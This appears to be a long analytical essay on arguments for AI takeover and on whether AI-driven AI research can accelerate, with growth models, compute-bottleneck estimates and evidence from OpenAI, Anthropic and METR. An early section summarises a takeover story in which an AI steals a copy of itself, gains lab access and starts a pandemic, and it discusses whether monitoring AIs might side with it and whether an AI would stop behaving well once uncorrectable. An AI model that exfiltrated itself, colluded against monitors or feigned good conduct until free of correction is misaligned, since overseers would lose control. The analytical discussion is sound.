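Commenters on the essay object that logical arguments are evidence too. They argue that if a person can already think of a way to fool the training process, that is a reason to worry that a much smarter AI will too, even if today's AI can't. One commenter complains that when researchers do get a model to deceive them in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

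A lack of examples today doesn't refute a claim about more capable systems. An engineer can know that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, because engineers have measured the strength of steel. There is no comparable body of measurements of how training forms an AI's goals, and a prediction of takeover can't be more certain than its premises about those goals.

The comparison to a coworker's cookies is also flawed. We trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people, and very few of them are poisoners. We have no such experience of superintelligent AI. Unlike the AI, the coworker also hasn't spent months being rewarded by a company for seeming generous.

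### The steps nobody has filled in

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus asks how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book settles none of these questions. In its main story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus notes that better security might have stopped Sable at each of these steps. For example, cheap, fast AI models could read its memory and emails for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to align those models either, so they might side with Sable. Whether a misaligned AI would win therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is, including for systems much weaker than Sable.

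Kraus also finds the people in the story implausibly passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects AI when the plague comes. In reality, an Anthropic researcher working with Claude announced a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, and by then people were already arguing loudly about whether to slow AI development. That makes a disaster less likely to take everyone by surprise, though people can see a danger and still fail to act. Kraus warns skeptics against declaring victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

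These gaps extend beyond one book. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. But their search ended in September 2024 and left out books and online essays, where much of the most detailed argument appears.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from an AI that has learned something slightly wrong, which certainly happens, to one that wants a particular distant future so much that nothing else it has learned to value restrains it. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't explained why training would produce the second kind of AI, or why it would do so before giving the AI decent goals that it would want to keep. They also need to explain why no weaker AI would attempt a takeover too early and expose the others. The critics haven't explained why an AI that behaves well while people can correct it would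 continue to do so once they can't. Comparisons with children and generated faces make it plausible that it would, but neither involves something that could overpower everyone else on Earth.

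## Can AI research speed itself up without running down?

Both sides accept that ideas in AI research get harder to find, but they disagree about whether automated researchers could multiply fast enough to make up for it. By late 2026 economists had a workable equation for the problem but only rough estimates of its inputs.

### The growth equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. Applied to AI, it is the formula given earlier, with L in place of R:

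growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs for a given result. L is the amount of research effort, and c sets the overall pace. As before, λ measures how well extra effort turns into progress, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. If β is 0.5, once the software is four times as good, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate.

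While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so L is the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = c × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If C stays fixed, the earlier condition depends only on λ and β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger and fades if β is larger. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

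Each doubling of the software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | the same | 1.15 times as long |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Thousandfold gain | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
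| Millionfold gain | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| Infinite gain | 46 months | never | never |

In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 87% as long as the one before, so the doublings take 6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + … months. The total is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, which means infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years.

The accelerating and fading cases would be hard to tell apart from early data, because after three doublings the accelerating one is only about five months ahead. Even in the fading case, shown in the right-hand column, software becomes a thousand times as efficient within ten years.

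The equation describes efficiency, not intelligence. Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for the result, because it is growth in the amount of research that AI of a fixed quality can do. He treats it as a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that would help more.

### What research has returned so far

λ and β are hard to estimate separately, but their ratio is enough to show which is larger. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, λ/β equals software's growth rate divided by that of research effort. A ratio above 1 means fully automated research would accelerate.

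In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use published figures to compare growth in software efficiency with growth in research inputs. They assume that software efficiency has tripled every year, and that the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year too. The ratio is then about 1, on the border between research speeding itself up and running down, so a small error in any of these figures would change the answer.

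The errors may be sizable. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has efficiency rising tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. That would make the ratio ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1, well within the explosive range. Another has efficiency rising only 2.5-fold a year in the first stage of training the largest models, which would make the ratio 0.83.

Other estimates leave the same doubt. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, which in this equation means that λ exceeds β by about 0.4. A 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues found it possible that λ exceeds β, but on imperfect and mixed evidence, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. (Erdil later co-wrote the Mechanize essay against Yudkowsky and Soares, so doubts about takeover needn't go with doubts about an explosion.)

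Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers AI that could run the whole development cycle by itself, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. Cunningham and colleagues report that β is above zero in Eth and Davidson's estimates for software. With a fixed number of researchers, better software therefore wouldn't make progress accelerate. Any acceleration would have to come from the additional AI researchers that better software lets a company run.

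The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more skeptical. According to Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Like Thorstad's examples, this is good evidence that β is above zero, but not that it is larger than λ. A rising cost per unit of progress is to be expected while companies pay people to do the research.

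### How strong the loop is now

The ratio λ/β is enough only for a laboratory where AI does all the research. In a real one, people and experiments still supply much of the effort, so better software raises L by less. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency

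If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or chips. The return to research is λ/β, which they set at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort. They calculate that this requires about 15 percent more research effort per point.

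Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much more research each point has brought. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown convincingly that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI. That speedup is 9 percent per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and the speedup would have to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

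They conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. I think the calculation supports this only weakly, because it combines a fairly generous figure for the engineers with a fairly cautious one for the software. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold drops to about 7 percent per point, which the 9 percent figure exceeds. That figure is also an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful for research, so the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones.

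In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam uses the same model but reaches a much more skeptical conclusion. Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, says the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15 ÷ 9).

An estimate based on laboratories' budgets instead of engineers' reports can easily produce a shortfall as large as Naam's. If a company spends its money sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers roughly reflects how much they contribute. Older estimates suggest that a one-point rise in ECI is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If these researchers account for a tenth of research spending, one point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to total research effort, which makes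 the loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

The answer then depends on that share, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. It may also be changing very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. An estimate of a tenth could be about right one month and badly out of date the next. But by the same arithmetic, the loop can't sustain itself until AI researchers take up at least half of all research spending, and at the low end of the estimates even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough.

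Naam says that better data could change his conclusion and that he may be underestimating AI progress, as forecasters have repeatedly done. He also points out that diminishing returns persist even when AI does all the research, but β already accounts for them.

A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. If each 1 percent gain in software leads to a further 0.6 percent, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5 percent. In the model, growth therefore settles at 2.5 times the pace it would have without the loop, provided that staff and chips keep growing as before. With Naam's figures, it would settle at only 1.1 to 1.25 times that pace. A study of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR suggests that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress there. If so, the loop could be much stronger than Naam thinks and still be too weak to sustain itself.

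*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the threshold with a number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person, and AI progress amplifies itself if each gain leads to more than one further gain of the same size. Extra staff or chips can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress alone doesn't prove that the loop has crossed the threshold. A loop that has just crossed it may also look ordinary.

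Burtsev also shows why studying one company at a time can be misleading. Suppose each gain at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further gains at the same laboratory and, through published papers and departing staff, 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

### Whether researchers can do without chips

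Even if AI can do all the thinking, a company may not be able to make good use of a million new researchers. That depends largely on λ, the exponent that relates the number of researchers to the speed of progress. A thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5, but only twice as fast if λ is 0.1.

Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the gains from running agents in parallel shrink very quickly. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents often solves problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more loss and repetition as companies add agents and computing power. If so, λ would fall as the workforce grew, whereas the equation treats it as constant. The experiments are more worrying if continued progress requires a few deep ideas than if research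 splits into thousands of separate questions, which is how Patel expects automated AI research to work.

The other problem is that experiments need computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what an explosion requires when the supply of chips is fixed. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other.

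| Researchers and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Replace each other easily (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | λ × (researchers' share of effort) is greater than β |
| Need each other (σ below 1) | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

In the middle case, if researchers account for half of the effort, λ has to be more than twice β. In the last case an explosion is very unlikely, because if ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to cause one.

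Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a 1 percent fall in the relative price leads a company to use more than 1 percent more computing power per researcher, the company is replacing one with the other. Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 give a σ of 2.58, which means researchers can replace computing power quite easily.

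Then they change one assumption and suppose that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, which use more computing power every year. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions about an explosion, depending on which assumption is used.

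Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. But Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

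This matters most for the pessimistic result, because a fixed ratio of research to training means that the number of full-size experiments never changes, and that number is one of the things the calculation is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The optimistic result has a problem too. If raw computing power were the right thing to count, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely.

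A better test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and see how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. They suggest that laboratories could more cheaply ask managers what they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Researchers can partly get around a shortage of chips by learning from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a full training run predicts the result just as well, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the same computing power. A one-time gain of this kind wouldn't sustain an intelligence explosion if researchers and experiments can't substitute for each other. But automated researchers might keep getting better at learning from small experiments, a possibility that Whitfill and Wu's model leaves out.

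Small experiments can also mislead. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many past efficiency gains were much larger for big models than for small ones. If that pattern continues, automated researchers could discover excellent methods that bring little benefit until the company has more chips. But it may not continue. Companies that expect more chips every year have little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed number, and might find some if they tried.

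Treating computing power as fixed is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues show that better AI can add to the acceleration by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips. But local opposition can stop data centers from being built, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What AI can learn from itself

Models also need data to learn from. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call progress in algorithms is progress in data. Some of these gains can be made only once, such as the gain from filtering bad text out of the training data. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about the exercises that models practice on later in training, which AI could help to design. Anson Ho and colleagues are more optimistic still. They argue that most improvements in algorithms get more out of the same data, so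 data need not hold progress back.

AI can already generate its own practice material where a computer can check the answers, but Ord doubts that this works everywhere. He suspects that where nothing can score the answers reliably, performance may level off even with unlimited computing power. He also points out that people leave much of what they know unwritten.

This limit might not affect the research loop if, as Patel argues, much of AI research has checkable answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore take seriously a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at software and mathematics but much more slowly at messier work. Such an acceleration would satisfy the growth equation without producing superintelligence, which has to be better than people at virtually everything.

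A narrow system might still find a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would also help in the messier fields. Or it might run out of things to improve. If the code that operates a company's chips already gets half of the performance the hardware allows, even a perfect programmer can only double that performance. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gains to come partly in "growth spurts", which end when the parts that AI can improve no longer limit the system.

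### The time around the loop

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if each small gain in software immediately put more researchers to work. In practice, a company first has to design, train and test a new model. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go around this loop once. By the theorem described earlier, growth reaches infinity only if the generation times add up to a finite total, so they have to shrink toward zero quickly enough. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … of a year do, but 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … of a year shrink too slowly.

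In the table's accelerating column, the sixth doubling takes three months and the twentieth takes 13 days, but a large training run today can take three months or more. If each generation of models must take at least three months, progress can stay on this schedule after the sixth doubling only if each new model brings more than one doubling.

AI research might speed itself up without running down, which is why Ord's result is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose AI starts at a level of 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level. The level rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes 3 million in the fifth new generation. At three months per generation, that takes 15 months. If the same rule is applied continuously, the level reaches infinity in the time of a single generation. Improving in steps removes the infinity, but growth is still much faster than exponential.

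Ord thinks forecasters have neglected a class of growth that outruns every exponential but never becomes infinite. One example is double exponential growth, in which a quantity might go from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million at equal intervals. The standard growth equation excludes this class, because any value of λ above β leads to infinity. More general continuous equations allow it only in a narrow range of cases. But if generations have a minimum length, growth falls into this class whenever each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

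Like Ord, I think loops of AI improvement very likely have a minimum length. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, such gains should soon run out. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. Burtsev finds a similar limit. If each gain leads to two more and a development cycle lasts six months, the extra progress can't double faster than every six months, no matter how much research a company does.

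In Ord's own sketch of an explosion, progress is exponential while people do the research, then speeds up as AI shortens each generation. Once the generations can't get any shorter, progress may become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and it finally levels off as the software approaches some limit. The phase in which growth speeds up could therefore end well before AI stops improving.

Ord points out that the growth rate of AI's abilities could rise by ten percentage points a month forever without the curve ever reaching infinity. Yet if abilities grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, many forecasters would take that for the start of a curve heading to infinity. To tell the difference, people would need to know how long each generation takes, which Ord suggests governments could require the leading laboratories to report.

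## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The evaluation group METR (2026) noted in July that some people use "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI's abilities feed back into making better AI, while others reserve the term for strong feedback. As late as December 2025, skeptics were still arguing that nobody had ever observed AI improving itself. They were already wrong under the loose definition, since programmers at AI companies were using AI to write code, but they were probably right under the strict one and may still be.

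People often conflate three steps of the explosion forecast: AI helps with AI research, this help makes AI improve faster, and the better AI then helps even more. There can be strong evidence for one step and weak evidence for the next. For example, a company may know that AI writes most of its code without knowing whether its models improve any faster as a result.

### How much AI can do alone

The most detailed figures on everyday research work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents finish a task without a person stepping in. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

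Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. They succeeded 29 percent of the time at building the environments in which models are trained and tested, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI warns that staff may give agents different tasks as the agents improve, so the rates from March and October may not cover the same mix of work.

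People still supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's safety researchers and those who work on the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though AI helped carry them out. Some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another told the company that researchers are still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

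Naam thinks OpenAI's earlier figures, from September, should make people wary of benchmarks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of the year, their 80 percent time horizon (the length of task at which they succeed 80 percent of the time) was about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80 percent horizon of three hours. Naam estimates from other benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage about four hours and GPT-6 Astra about 11, or 16 and 44 times the horizon in OpenAI's own research.

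The two measures differ mainly because they cover different kinds of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the benchmark's designers made the tasks self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success. Work inside a company is rarely like that. An agent may need to know which version of a dataset is current, or what a colleague tried last month. A researcher at OpenAI can also step in because the plan has changed or to save time, which doesn't happen on a benchmark.

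The strict 80 percent standard doesn't explain much of the gap. If OpenAI's two groups of tasks typically take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and success falls with task length along the kind of curve that METR fits, the agents' 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. In March, the best AI could do half of the benchmark tasks that take a person 12 hours. The agents' 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17 between March and October. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, but they suggest that the agents learned to do longer jobs without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

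That matters because, as Naam points out, an AI running research by itself would have to string together many tasks, some of which take people weeks or months. If every 15 minutes of work carried an independent 14 percent risk of failure, the AI would rarely complete long tasks. The last column below shows the expected success rate on that assumption for tasks of three and six hours.

| Length of task | March | October | With separate risks |
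|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 16% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3% |

The agents do much better than that, especially on the longer tasks. They may be catching some of their own mistakes, or their failures may cluster in particular tasks. Either way, extrapolating from a short reliable horizon doesn't prove that AI can't do long research projects.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails on most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help meets that definition only because the definition allows human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Anthropic's models appear to need human involvement too. Naam reports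 that they collaborate on or lead more than 90 percent of research and development tasks but complete none of them autonomously.

AI clearly helps with AI research but doesn't yet do it alone. The time it saves is harder to estimate, because an agent that needs correcting twice may still save its user most of a day.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI speeds up programmers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when AI was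 allowed. Outside experts in economics and machine learning overestimated the savings even more, predicting nearly 40 percent.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on code they knew very well, and METR's 95 percent interval ran from a 2 percent slowdown to a 39 percent one. But the trial is the best evidence about how well people judge AI's effect on their own work. The programmers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.8).

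METR ran another study with newer tools, starting in August 2025, and published the results in February 2026. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in total. The original group now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new group 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the original group and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new one.

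METR doesn't trust these numbers. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also reduced participation. The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful. METR thinks the true speedup was likely larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence about how much larger.

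Because these trials are so hard to run, companies have surveyed their staff instead. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff had reported half that a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May 2026, METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way they were framed.

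The overestimate found in the trial is too small to explain away the figure of 12. If Anthropic's staff overrated AI by the same factor of 1.5, they would still be eight times as productive. But AI also changes which tasks people take on, as some programmers told METR in its second study. When AI does a job that would have taken a week by hand, it saves a week only if someone would have done the job anyway. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a stricter test to a smaller claim, that Claude Mythos Preview had made staff four times as productive. If it had, Anthropic should be just as willing to give up its AI in exchange for each employee doing four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay considers this very unlikely, and few people who say "4x" have that comparison in mind.

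Counting code avoids relying on opinion, but it can overstate productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, and that in the second quarter of 2026 engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that it still implies a large gain, though others at METR disagree. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers are more than twice as productive under every standard economic model Kwa tried.

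A textbook formula shows how such an argument works. It makes research output proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of research, eight times as much code doubles research output, because 8^⅓ = 2. The weak point is the assumption that a line of AI code is as useful as a line written by a person. If AI writes two lines where a person would have written one, eight times as many lines amount to only four times as much useful code, and research output grows by a factor of 4^⅓, or about 1.6.

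OpenAI took a better approach by asking 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. A team of ten that would give up four people to keep its agents is in effect saying that each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 without them. That is much lower than the figures people give when asked directly for a multiple. The answers are still opinions, and teams that have reorganized around agents would suffer more from losing them suddenly than if they had never had them.

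### A doubled pace at Anthropic

None of this shows directly whether AI models now improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, provides the important evidence on that question. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic excluded some especially sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld a small amount of data.

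METR measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR says most of the people who worked on the project now hold this view, though not everyone agreed.

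Much of the evidence comes from models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. The documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, gave the acceleration as 1.7 times, and METR got a higher number because it included newer models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

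A faster pace doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR credits AI with around 80 percent of the current acceleration but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

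The 80 percent is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the whole pace. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). With METR's low and high figures for the pace, the result is about 1.2 and 2.1.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR later judged that this public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's statement could still have been literally true, because a company can move twice as fast as it did a year ago while AI makes it only 1.7 times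 as fast as it would be without AI. But readers who concluded from the statement that nothing dramatic was happening were wrong.

Outsiders can't check the assessment, which is its most serious weakness. METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it concedes that the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a decent reason, but it means everyone else has to rely on a number, an interval and METR's reputation. METR takes no payment for its work, though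 AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

Even with all the evidence available, AECI might mislead. It favors easily checked tasks, where AI improves fastest, so progress on messier work could be slower. METR also says that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. In the other direction, AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects on real work, and some of the growth rates METR saw had recently gone up again.

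### Speeding up for other reasons

An earlier study shows why the choice of baseline matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of AI ability, all based on public models. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data and checked how well each predicted later scores. Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the measures: Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score.

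A pair of straight lines fit all three measures best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine an exact growth rate. The remaining measure, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, and companies hadn't trained for conditions like those. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison.

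This is good evidence that progress accelerated, but weak evidence that AI caused it. Progress sped up when companies adopted a new way of training in 2024, when AI was of little use to AI researchers, so a change of method can double the pace by itself. Anthropic's later adoption of this method may also have helped lower its baseline, since it released its first reasoning model only in February 2025, almost a year into METR's comparison period. If so, part of the 1.9 reflects Anthropic's move to reasoning models, and AI might deserve less than 80 percent of the credit. However, METR's break comes in October 2025, well after that release.

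OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. If the two rates are comparable, progress is now only about 1.2 times as fast at OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily.

The Anthropic and Epoch results may not be fully comparable. The periods overlap, but Epoch's baseline covers only the era of reasoning models, so progress has to be faster to count as an acceleration than it does against Anthropic's. The indexes also contain different tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's has more programming and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. Todd would watch Anthropic's index most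 closely, because skill at long programming jobs matters more for a feedback loop. That's sensible, but Anthropic's index, which is growing fastest, is also the one closest to what AI companies are training for.

The evidence makes it likely that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by October 2026, probably by less than a factor of two. AI plausibly had a similar effect at other companies, but OpenAI's numbers make it risky to assume the effect was the same size.

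### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A single doubling can't show whether the pace will keep rising. It is as consistent with a one-time boost from better tools as with a feedback loop that will go on to triple and quadruple the pace. In the simple model of the loop, if the pace settled at twice its old level, the loop would be only half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would become a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, and it concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and it says it isn't confident in its current one. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version of the assessment, so this finding is harder to evaluate than the others.

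People at both companies still choose the ideas and correct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. If agents also took over the choosing and correcting, the past year's data would be a poor guide to what happened next.

The use of agents is growing very fast. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day that a human researcher worked, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. By October the figure was 5.7. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September, and the heaviest users used $23,000 worth. But these figures measure inputs, and as TechRadar points out, more activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific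 progress.

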